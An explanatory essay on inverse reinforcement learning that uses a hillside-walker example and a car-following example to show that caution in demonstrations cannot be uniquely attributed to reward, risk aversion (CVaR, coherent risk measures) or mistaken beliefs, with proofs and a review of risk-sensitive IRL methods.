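# Careful demonstrators: telling a value for safety from risk aversion and from mistaken beliefs about the environment

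## Three reasons a person may act carefully

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical score for outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise it. An IRL program instead starts from a record of somebody's behaviour and searches for the score under which that behaviour makes sense. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

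This approach is appealing because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Nobody has a formula for a good route through a city, but travellers' past trips provide plenty of evidence about which routes are good. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its developers used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%.

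A value for safety is hard to identify from a person's route alone. A traveller who avoids a steep road may care a great deal about accidents, dislike gambles, or believe that the road is more dangerous than it is, and the route is the same in each case.

### What an IRL method takes in and returns

Suppose a walker crosses the same hillside every day and can take either a path along a ledge, where they might fall, or a longer detour that is completely safe. An observer, either a person or a program, watches which path the walker takes.

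The observer describes the walk as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. Its *states* are the situations the walker can be in: at the fork, across the hill, or at the bottom of the drop. The *actions* are what the walker can do in a state, here taking the ledge or the detour. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the walker wants it, and *cost* is that number with its sign reversed. The walker's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The walker is called the *demonstrator* because the observer learns from the walker.

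Suppose the detour brings a certain loss of 2 in time and effort. The observer puts the chance of a fall from the ledge at 1% and the loss from a fall at 100, and assumes the ledge path brings no other loss. The average loss from the ledge is then 0.01 × 100 = 1, half that of the detour, so by these figures the detour is a mistake.

On longer journeys an action also matters for where it leads. The value of action a in state s, with the usual symbol Q(s, a), therefore adds the immediate reward to the average value of what follows:

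Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r is the reward function, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. The sum runs over all possible next states, and β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The hillside involves only one choice, so by the observer's figures Q is −1 for the ledge and −2 for the detour.

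An IRL method takes in the states, the actions, the dynamics and a record of which action the demonstrator took in which state, and returns a reward function. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, give the example of an expert driver parking a car. Instruments can log the driver's states and actions, and a car simulator can supply the dynamics, so only the reward is unknown. Some methods return a range of candidate reward functions instead of a single one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), for example, combines prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to derive a probability distribution over reward functions.

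A reward function lets the observer predict how the walker would act on any hill whose dynamics the observer knows, even one the walker has never crossed. Simply copying the walker's policy would give little guidance on such an unfamiliar hill. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, give this ability to generalise as the advantage of learning preferences over learning a policy directly.

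People are not perfectly consistent, so the observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption that links the demonstrator's reward, beliefs and attitude to risk with the actions the observer sees. The usual one is *soft-optimal* choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks towards 0, the demonstrator takes the best action every time, and as σ grows, the choice becomes closer to uniformly random. The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive this formula by assuming that people always take the best action, but partly for temporary reasons that the observer cannot see. Work in IRL instead assumes a direct preference for varied behaviour.

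With σ = 1, an observer who thinks that the ledge costs 1 and the detour 2 expects the detour on about 27 walks in 100. One detour is therefore not very surprising, but noise alone would produce ten detours in ten walks only about twice in a million. Noise of this kind can bring the odds between two paths closer to even, but it can never make the worse path the more likely choice. If the walker takes the detour more often than not, the observer is wrong about the walker in some way.

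### The two standard assumptions

Standard IRL leaves only one thing for the observer to have wrong, because it fixes the rest in advance.

It assumes that the demonstrator is *risk-neutral*, meaning that they judge an action only by its average cost and ignore the spread of possible costs. Singh and colleagues called this the prevalent modelling assumption in 2017. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) still found it in most IRL models.

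It also assumes that the demonstrator knows the dynamics. The formula for Q contains a single p, and the standard method sets it to the real probabilities, which treats the walker as planning with the same probabilities as the observer. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, pointed out that most earlier algorithms made this assumption, and Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, describe IRL as making it too. Economists call it "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust consider it a strong assumption.

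Recent theory starts from much the same assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with a soft-optimal expert, then relaxes this to an expert who, in every environment, still acts on some reward close to the true one. Such a model does not represent a mistaken belief about the environment separately, and can account for one only as a slightly different reward.

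Banerjee and colleagues accept that people are not in fact near-optimal, but say the assumption survives because it allows algorithms that scale up and predictions that generalise. The method's assumptions lead it to attribute all of the walker's caution to the reward function. If the walker is risk-neutral and knows that the chance of a fall is 1%, they will prefer the detour only if 1% of the cost of a fall exceeds 2, which means that a fall costs them more than 200.

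### Where else the caution could come from

In orthodox decision theory, a choice depends on how much a person values each outcome (its utility) and how likely the person thinks it is (its probability). In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) argues for a third factor, the person's attitude to risk. Any of the three can make a person careful.

A person may act carefully because they strongly value avoiding harm. Their reward function then has a large negative number at the bad outcome. As in the standard method, they still use the correct probabilities and take the plain average of the rewards, so their caution comes entirely from what they value.

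A person may instead be averse to risk. *Risk attitude* is how the spread of possible outcomes, apart from their average, affects a choice. In Buchak's example, a person chooses between a start-up job, which could turn out anywhere from very bad to very good and has an average value of 4.01, and a stable job worth exactly 4. A risk-neutral person takes the start-up job. A risk-averse person might weight each additional benefit by the square of the probability of getting at least that much, so a benefit with an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and one with a 30% chance gets only 0.09. This person values the start-up job at 3.10 and takes the stable one, even though both people agree on how good and how likely each outcome is. Buchak argues that such people are rational, which matters for a machine that has to decide whether to respect their caution or correct it.

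The person may instead have a false belief about the dynamics. This belief is called the *internal dynamics model*, and Reddy and colleagues' central observation is that behaviour that looks poor in the real world can be nearly optimal under that model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) explicitly separated three unknowns: the agent's reward function, its belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics.

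In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) built a simulated agent that shows how such a belief can lead to excessive care. The agent moved around a grid where moves sometimes went astray, and it underestimated the chance of each move's most likely result. It planned a long route around a region of penalties that it would probably have avoided on a shorter one. Mistaken beliefs about the environment can also make people careless. In a simulated driving task by Banerjee and colleagues, ice made the car slip sideways with probability 0.4, and hitting a parked car carried a 100-point penalty. Optimal drivers went around both patches of ice, while a driver with a strong bias towards ignoring ice drove straight over them.

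An observer who calls a person's belief false may be the one with the wrong figure. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a plan can look irrational because the person knows more than the observer thinks. Someone who has walked the ledge for years may know about loose stones. In the hillside example, we assume that the observer's 1% is correct.

### Putting a number on risk aversion

A *risk measure* is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number. A risk-neutral person uses the average cost. A common cautious alternative, with roots in finance, is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1, CVaR is the average over all cases. Smaller values of α describe a person who considers only a smaller share of the worst outcomes.

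When only one loss is possible, the formula is short. If a loss c happens with probability p, and nothing is lost otherwise, then for any p no larger than α

CVaR = pc/α

Out of 300 walks along the ledge, about three end in a fall, at a loss of 100 each, so the average loss over all 300 walks is 1. A person with α = 1/3 looks only at the worst 100 walks. These include all three falls and 97 walks without one, so their average loss is 300/100 = 3. If p, the probability of a fall, were larger than α, the worst cases would all be falls and CVaR would equal c, the loss from one fall.

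Singh and colleagues define one version of CVaR as the average of all costs at or above a cut-off, which is the lowest value that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α. They restrict this version to continuous distributions, and it would give the wrong answer for a fall, which either happens or does not. With α = 1/3, the cut-off on the ledge is 0, because 99% of walks cost nothing. Every walk costs at least 0, so the average would include all walks and come out as 1 instead of 3.

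A more general formula avoids the problem. For an uncertain cost Z,

CVaR(Z) = the smallest value, over all numbers t, of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α

where E stands for the average. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that this expression often serves as the definition, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) that it stays valid without continuity. Rockafellar and Uryasev derived the basic properties of CVaR for losses that can come in discrete lumps in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. On the ledge, any t between 0 and c gives t + p(c − t)/α, which is the same as pc/α + t(1 − p/α). As long as p is no larger than α, the second term cannot be negative, so the smallest value comes at t = 0 and equals pc/α. Values of t below 0 or above c do no better.

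### Walkers A, B and C

Three walkers come to the fork, and all take the detour. Walker A regards a fall as three times as bad as the observer supposed. Walker B agrees with the observer about how bad and how likely a fall is, but judges uncertain costs by CVaR with α = 1/3. Walker C counts a fall as 100, as the observer does, and takes plain averages, but believes the chance of falling is 3%.

| | Cost of a fall | Believed chance of a fall | Rule for uncertain costs | Cost of the ledge path |
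|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's guess | 100 | 1% | average | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Walker A | 300 | 1% | average | 0.01 × 300 = 3 |
| Walker B | 100 | 1% | CVaR, α = 1/3 | 0.01 × 100 ÷ 1/3 = 3 |
| Walker C | 100 | 3% | average | 0.03 × 100 = 3 |

Each walker compares a ledge that costs 3 with a detour that costs 2. If each chooses soft-optimally with σ = 1, using the costs in the last column, each takes the detour on about 73 walks in 100, so noise in their choices does not tell them apart either. The numbers in this example match exactly, but the next section proves that the difficulty extends well beyond it.

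A machine that plans walks for one of these people needs to identify which of them it has watched. For A, it should take the detour and, on every other hill too, treat falls as three times as bad as the observer first assumed. B wants bad outcomes to get extra weight in every uncertain decision, including those that don't involve ledges, but has no special aversion to falling. C has the values the observer first assumed and would take the ledge if told the true chance of falling, so a machine that keeps copying C's detours leaves C worse off by an average of 1 per walk. Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral and well informed, so it would give the machine a reward function like A's in all three cases.

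## Why the same careful choices fit all three explanations

The three walkers matched because the cost of the ledge is a product. Let q be the chance of a fall that a walker believes in, with c and α as before and α = 1 for a plain average. As long as q is no larger than α, a walker who always picks the cheaper path takes the detour whenever

qc/α > 2

Each detour therefore gives the observer one inequality in three unknowns. A high cost of falling, an exaggerated chance of falling or a small α can push the left side above 2, and so can milder versions of all three combined. For example, a walker with c = 150, q = 1.5% and α = 3/4 puts the cost of the ledge at 3, as walkers A, B and C do.

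### Why more walks do not help

A perfectly consistent walker takes the detour every day, so the observer learns only that qc/α > 2. A noisy walker is more informative, because the frequency of detours depends on how much worse the ledge seems than the detour. Under soft-optimal choice, the log odds of a detour are (qc/α − 2)/σ. Walkers A, B and C take the detour on 73% of walks, so an observer who knows that σ = 1 can infer that qc/α = 3. After 10,000 walks, the observer would know this value to within about 0.05. More walks would make the estimate more precise but would never reveal q, c and α separately. An observer who doesn't know σ can't determine even qc/α, since a walker with σ = 2 and qc/α = 4 also takes the detour 73% of the time.

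Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same separation in general. If the record covers every state and action many times, simple counts converge to the demonstrator's policy and to the real dynamics. Cao et al. therefore treat both as known and ask what the observer can conclude about the reward, so any doubt that remains is not due to a shortage of data.

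A false belief and a preference can always explain the same choices if the reward function can be anything at all, even when the observer watches a walker make hundreds of different choices across a whole mountain range. The longer journey would help if the observer knew in advance that the preference had a simple form, because one false belief would be unlikely to lead to the same choices as one strong preference every time.

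### A reward for every belief

The proof uses the equations that define a soft-optimal demonstrator. We can set σ = 1, because, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note, observed choices cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise. Let q(s′ | s, a) be the demonstrator's internal dynamics model, the probability they give to reaching s′ after action a in state s. Then

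Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ q(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum in the first line runs over next states, and the sum in the second runs over actions. These two lines are the *soft Bellman equation*, and the third is a shorter form of the earlier soft-optimal formula. V(s) is slightly above the value of the best action. At the fork, where the walkers value the ledge at −3 and the detour at −2, V(s) is log(e⁻³ + e⁻²), or about −1.69.

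Now choose three things freely: a policy π that gives every action some probability, a set of beliefs q, and a function V that gives each state a number. Define the reward as

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ q(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

We can check that this reward produces the chosen policy by substituting it into the first equation. The believed average of V cancels, leaving Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). The exponential of this is π(a | s) exp V(s). Since the probabilities add up to 1, summing over all actions gives exp V(s), whose logarithm is V(s), as the second equation requires. The third equation then gives π(a | s), so a demonstrator with this reward and these beliefs would behave exactly as observed.

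The check does not rule out a second V for the same reward, which could give a different policy. Suppose there were two solutions, and let g be the largest difference between them in any state. The average next value under the demonstrator's beliefs can differ by at most g, discounting reduces this to βg, and taking the logarithm of the sum cannot increase it. So g is at most βg. If β is below 1, g must therefore be 0, and the two solutions are the same.

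Cao and colleagues proved this for a demonstrator who plans with the real dynamics, and showed that each choice of V goes with exactly one reward. The algebra is the same whether or not the probabilities are the real ones, so the result also holds for any false belief about the dynamics. They also give a version for journeys with a fixed number of steps, where β can be 1.

### Adding a risk attitude

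Let ρ(V | s, a) be the number that the demonstrator's risk measure puts on the uncertain next step. For CVaR, this is the average of V over the worst share α of next states. With ρ in place of the believed average, the reward becomes

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β ρ(V | s, a)

and the extra term cancels just as before. The argument that V is unique also survives. If no next value changes by more than g, the average of the worst ones cannot change by more than g either.

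So for every pairing of a belief with a risk attitude of this kind, some reward makes the observed policy soft-optimal. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot rule out any pairing. The proof assumes that the demonstrator weighs risk one step at a time, so it does not directly cover someone who applies CVaR once to the total loss over a whole journey.

On the hillside, we can fix the reward for the detour at −2, take β = 1 and let the walk end across the hill with value 0. The formula then gives the reward for setting foot on the ledge, apart from any fall, as −3 minus the number the walker puts on what comes next. Each of these people takes the detour on 73 walks in 100:

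| Walker | Believed chance of a fall | Rule for uncertain outcomes | Value of a fall | Reward for the ledge itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | average | −300 | 0 |
| B | 1% | CVaR, α = 1/3 | −100 | 0 |
| C | 3% | average | −100 | 0 |
| Dislikes ledges | 1% | average | −100 | −2 |
| Loves ledges, expects to fall | 50% | average | −100 | +47 |
| Would enjoy a fall, hates ledges | 1% | average | +100 | −4 |

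Nobody would take the last two people seriously, but an observer who has only the walks has no grounds for dismissing them.

The two formulas also show what happens when an observer applies the standard assumptions to somebody who does not meet them. Let r be the demonstrator's real reward and V their real values. An observer who assumes risk neutrality and correct beliefs can explain the same behaviour, with the same V, by the reward

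r(s, a) + β [ρ(V | s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where p is the real dynamics. The term in brackets is the difference between how the demonstrator rates the uncertain next step and how a well-informed, risk-neutral person with the same values would rate it. It is negative wherever the demonstrator is more pessimistic than that, so the pessimism turns into a dislike of particular actions. For walker C the term is −3 − (−1) = −2 on the ledge. The observer would conclude that C dislikes ledges, like the fourth person in the table. The fall cost of 300 in the previous section came out only because the observer assumed that the ledge path brings no loss apart from a fall.

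One reward even fits under all beliefs and risk attitudes at once. If V is zero everywhere, its believed average and its CVaR are both zero, and the reward is log π(a | s). Van der Laan and colleagues use this reward as a convenient stand-in for the real one. For the walkers, it is about −1.31 for the ledge and −0.31 for the detour. It includes no penalty for a fall, so the chance of falling has no effect on the choices of a person with this reward.

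### Reward shaping

Suppose now that the observer somehow knows the demonstrator's beliefs and risk attitude, and that the demonstrator is well informed and risk-neutral. The reward is still not settled, because V remains free. Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by

Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

for some function Φ of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell had described changes of this form in 1999 under the name *reward shaping*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the result in both directions: two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy if they differ by a shaping term, and only then. Kang traces it to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar from 2002.

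Walker A and the person who dislikes ledges are an example. Lowering the value of a fall by 200 makes the ledge worse by 1% of 200, and raising the reward for the ledge by 2 compensates exactly. But the compensation is only right for a 1% chance of falling. On a safer hill, where the chance is 0.1%, A would put the ledge at 0.3 and take it, while the other person would put it at 2.1 and slightly prefer the detour. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards which no observer could tell apart under the old dynamics can predict different behaviour under new ones. (This is also why watching the same person in several environments can help, as a later section explains.)

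On the original hill, shaping does much less harm than a mistake about beliefs. A shaping term adds the same amount to the value of every plan from a given starting point, so it never changes which plan is better. This lets van der Laan and colleagues compare policies without settling on one reward. At the real 1%, A and the person who dislikes ledges both lose 3 on average by taking the ledge and 2 by taking the detour, so a machine serves both by choosing the detour. For walker C the ledge is better, so an observer who is wrong about C's beliefs gives bad advice even on the original hill.

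A demonstrator's policy gives the observer far fewer numbers than the observer has to infer. With n states and k actions, a policy contains n(k − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A reward function contains nk. Cao and colleagues point out that the difference, n, is exactly the number of values V(s) that the observer can choose freely. Beliefs add far more, because each of the nk state-action pairs needs its own probabilities over next states, n − 1 of them free. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, the observer learns 300 numbers from the policy and has to infer 400 for the reward and 39,600 for the beliefs, before adding any for risk. Rawat and Rust do a similar count for reward, beliefs and discount factor and conclude that behaviour alone can only narrow down the combination.

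### Whether simplicity can decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot rule out the explanation that a demonstrator loves ledges but expects to fall half the time just by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with a more general version of the problem. They call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. The planner contains everything about a person except what they want, so it includes both B's use of CVaR and C's belief in a 3% chance. An observer who sees the policy has to split it into a planner and a reward. If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.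 They call this a "no free lunch" result, after similar theorems in optimisation. It also means that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, under some reward function that fits the observations, the machine falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could produce.

Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this one remains even if the observer sees the person in more environments, because the planner can ignore the reward there too.

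Armstrong and Mindermann then ask what happens if the observer prefers simple pairs of planner and reward. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
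- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits must generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd pair needs only that program and a few extra lines. Similarly, any sensible pair has an opposite of almost the same complexity, with the signs of both the reward and the planner reversed. For example, the opposite of a person who hates falling and plans well is a person who loves falling and plans as badly as possible. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward.

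Armstrong and Mindermann prove this half of the argument, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture the other half, that the sensible pair is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible pair has to record every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. They add that judgments of what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to another, so the policy alone cannot determine what is irrational.

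One objection to this half is that a sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, since human behaviour is complex too. The absurd pairs, which have to contain a program for the policy, would then be slightly longer, and a strict preference for the shortest program would select the sensible pair. I think this objection is good, but it leaves the observer with little to rely on, because the sensible pair would be shorter than its opposite by only the few symbols needed to reverse two signs. Both fit the behaviour perfectly, so further observation would not widen the gap.

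An observer cannot tell the three walkers apart by preferring the simplest explanation, because each walker differs from the observer's first guess by a single number.

### What people assume about each other

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

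Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare cards. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has them. The two explanations give Alice opposite goals and opposite beliefs, so both lead her to call.

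Most people would guess that Alice wants the money. Someone who knew her could watch what she does when she can see Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting her behavior also takes assumptions. Inspecting the reasoning in her head would help only if the observer knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

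An observer can avoid the equivalence by restricting the possible explanations, commonly by letting the reward depend on only a few features. If the walkers care only about time and falls, the ledge itself has a reward of zero, which rules out the last three people in the table. On a large grid, this restriction leaves far fewer unknowns than observations, so the policy might not match any setting of the unknowns. In that case, the observer learns that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. The proof guarantees that adding features will restore the fit without changing the assumed beliefs or risk attitude. A restricted model that does fit may still be wrong. For example, a person with a penalty of 2 for the ledge fits the model perfectly, but the observer would wrongly infer that the person has a penalty of 300 for a fall.

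Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* of the opposite danger in transport research, where a flexible reward can fit the effects of trip-recording errors or road closures as if they were preferences. An observer who did not know about a landslide on the ledge path would also think the demonstrator avoided the path out of caution.

Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state, the *anchor action*. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing an engine, whose price the company knew. These known rewards supply exactly the n numbers that the policy lacks, and Kang shows how to recover all the other rewards from them. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, since an observer with the wrong anchor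 still gets a perfect fit and may then mispredict what people do when circumstances change. Both descriptions are right, and nobody can test the anchor against behaviour because a wrong one fits perfectly too. The calculation also takes the dynamics as given. Running it with a different belief about them, or with CVaR in place of the average, produces a different reward that has the same anchor and fits just as well.

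The observer could also ask the walker how likely a fall is. An answer of 1% would leave A and B possible, and it would rule out C only if people act on the probabilities they state. A walker might repeat the 1% from a sign at the trailhead but still choose paths as though the chance were 3%, and this walker's choices would look exactly like B's.

Finally, the observer may assume that some quantities stay the same from one setting to another. Suppose a second hill has a real 2% chance of a fall, and the walker's choices there put the ledge at 4. If A's fall cost and B's α carry over, both should put it at 6. C fits if C always adds two percentage points to the real chance, but not if C multiplies it by three. A also fits if the ground on the second hill is softer and a fall there costs only 200. The observer again has to assume which of these quantities carries over, because the data don't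 determine it. Lazzati and Metelli meet the same difficulty with risk attitudes alone, which demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any behavioural model of people will be free of error. They think it is more useful to ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model came closer to how the demonstrator chose. That is a reason to model risk attitudes and beliefs explicitly, even though the choice of model rests partly on assumptions.

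## Inferring risk attitude as a set of feared probabilities

Singh and colleagues developed *risk-sensitive IRL*, which lets an observer attribute a person's caution to a pessimistic view of the probabilities as well as to the reward function. The method searches a class of risk measures, so the observer does not have to assume that the person follows CVaR or any other particular formula.

### Coherent risk measures

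The class comes from finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called measures with all four *coherent*:

- *Monotonicity*: if one gamble never costs more than another, however things turn out, it is no riskier.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain cost of 5 to a gamble raises its risk by 5.
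- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- *Subadditivity*: two gambles together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never counts against a person.

The plain average and CVaR both have all four properties. The average plus the variance does not, because doubling every cost quadruples the variance.

A representation theorem gives every coherent risk measure the same form. If Z(i) is the cost in case i, then a risk measure is coherent exactly when some fixed set P of probability distributions satisfies

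ρ(Z) = the largest value, over all q in P, of Σ q(i) Z(i)

Singh and colleagues call P the *risk envelope*. A person with a coherent risk measure evaluates each action by its average cost under the distribution in the envelope that makes that average highest. If the envelope contains only the real probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every distribution, the person considers only the worst possible outcome.

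The envelope for CVaR contains every distribution that multiplies no real probability by more than 1/α. Walker B has α = 1/3 and knows that the chance of a fall is 1%, so B's envelope contains every chance of a fall from 0 to 3%. The worst of these for somebody on the ledge is 3%, which gives the same cost of 3 as before.

Walker C takes a plain average with a believed chance of 3%. This is also a coherent risk measure, with an envelope that contains a single distribution. The four properties don't depend on the real probabilities, so an average based on any false belief about probabilities satisfies them. B and C differ only in the lower part of their envelopes, which would affect B's choices only if falling were better than not falling.

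### Cutting down the envelope

Singh and colleagues divide the dynamics into a fixed rule and the probabilities of *disturbances*, which are random events outside the demonstrator's control, such as another car braking. The rule gives the next state from the current state, the demonstrator's action and the disturbance. They assume that the demonstrator knows the rule and the possible disturbances, but not their probabilities. Their model therefore allows a mistake like C's, but represents it in the same envelope as any aversion to risk.

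Their simplest algorithm handles a single decision and assumes the costs are known. Suppose a driver follows another car at a distance of u metres, between 0 and 10. If the car ahead brakes, the cost is (10 − u)² + 100, where the 100 represents the fright of braking hard at any distance. If it does not brake, the cost is u², because the driver wants to keep up. A driver who minimises average cost and believes the chance of braking is v will choose u = 10v. The real chance is 30%, so a risk-neutral driver who knows this would stay 3 metres behind, but the observer sees the driver stay 6 metres behind.

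The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Start with every possible distribution over the disturbances. In the example, v can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Find the distributions under which no small change to the observed action would lower its average cost. (If the action is already at its upper or lower limit, only changes in the other direction count.) Only v = 0.6 passes.
3. Among these, find the distribution that gives the observed action the highest average cost, and call that cost τ′. At 6 metres, braking costs 116 and no braking costs 36, so τ′ = 0.6 × 116 + 0.4 × 36 = 84.
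4. Remove every distribution that would give the observed action an average cost above τ′. Here that means every v above 0.6.
5. Repeat with the next observed action, starting from the distributions that remain.

Steps 2 and 3 together form a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With three disturbances, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each action can rule out the part of it on one side of a straight line. With more disturbances, the boundary is a flat surface, and the action can rule out everything on one side of it, which is called a half-space.

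The cut never removes part of the true envelope. At the observed action, one or more distributions in the envelope give the highest average cost. Some mixture of them must pass step 2, since otherwise the driver could have lowered the worst-case cost by changing the action slightly. The average cost under that mixture equals the driver's worst-case cost, so τ′ is at least that high. No distribution in the envelope gives a higher average cost than the worst case, so the cut removes none of them.

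In the example, the algorithm is left with every v from 0 to 0.6, and more observations of the driver keeping the same distance would not change this. A risk-neutral driver who wrongly believes that the chance is 60% would produce this result, and so would a risk-averse driver whose envelope runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The algorithm infers a wide envelope for the mistaken driver only because it started with every distribution and nothing in the driver's behavior ruled out the low ones.

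The convergence proof by Singh and colleagues contains a more general version of this point. When the cost is convex in the action, meaning that its curve bends upwards throughout, each observed action also has the lowest average cost under some single distribution. A false belief can therefore explain any one choice, but a single fixed belief may not explain many choices together, because different situations may require different distributions. If the costs are known and convex, an observer can check whether one belief explains them all by collecting the distributions that pass step 2 for each action. If one distribution passes for every action, a risk-neutral person with that belief would have done the same.

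### What the convergence theorem promises

Singh and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the remaining set of distributions correctly predicts the demonstrator's action in every state in the region the demonstrations come from. They do not prove that the set equals the true envelope. In the driving example, the set from 0 to 0.6 correctly predicts 6 metres for both drivers.

The theorem also has demanding conditions. The observer needs infinitely many demonstrations, from states that come arbitrarily close to every state in the region, and each demonstrated action must be exactly optimal. The costs must be known, vary continuously with the state, and be strictly convex in the action, so that there is always a single best action. A walker at the fork has only two options, so the convexity condition is not met. It is an open problem whether the result extends to non-convex costs.

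In a simulation with three disturbances, 10 state variables and 5 controls, the remaining set came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. Prediction errors on new cases had already dropped sharply after 10. The simulated demonstrators were perfectly consistent, unlike real people.

With little data, the remaining set is too large, and the model predicts more caution than the person has. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues found this for one of ten participants in a driving game in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, an earlier version of the work. This participant's set still covered almost every distribution, and the prediction error was 11.6, compared with 5.6 for a risk-neutral model. They also note that the algorithm cannot restore distributions it has removed from the set. If a driver changes from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway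 through, it will still conclude that the driver is risk-averse.

### When the costs are unknown too

Usually the observer does not know the costs either. Singh and colleagues then write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance or change of speed, with unknown weights c(h). The average cost of an action under a distribution v becomes

Σ v(j) c(h) φ(h, j)

where φ(h, j) is the value of feature h if disturbance j happens, and the sum runs over all features and disturbances. The probabilities and the weights enter only as products v(j)c(h), as they did for the walkers.

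Singh and colleagues predict actions from the products, without separating probabilities from weights. They replace each product with a new variable z(j, h), which makes the problem linear again, and cut down the set of possible tables of z as before.

Singh and colleagues separate them by using the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The weights can be scaled to add up to 1 as well, because multiplying all costs by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. Summing z(j, h) over all disturbances then gives c(h), and summing it over all features gives v(j).

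This works only if the observer has found the right values of z, and the behaviour may not determine them. Suppose two drivers both use plain averages, and there are separate features for the cost of being too close if the car ahead brakes and the cost of being too far back if it does not. The fixed 100 does not affect these drivers' choice of distance. One driver gives the features equal weight but believes the chance of braking is 60%, so the products of probability and weight are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. The other knows the chance is 30% but gives being too close 3.5 times the weight, so the ratio is 0.3 × 3.5 to 0.7. Both ratios are 1.5, so both drivers stay 6 metres behind.

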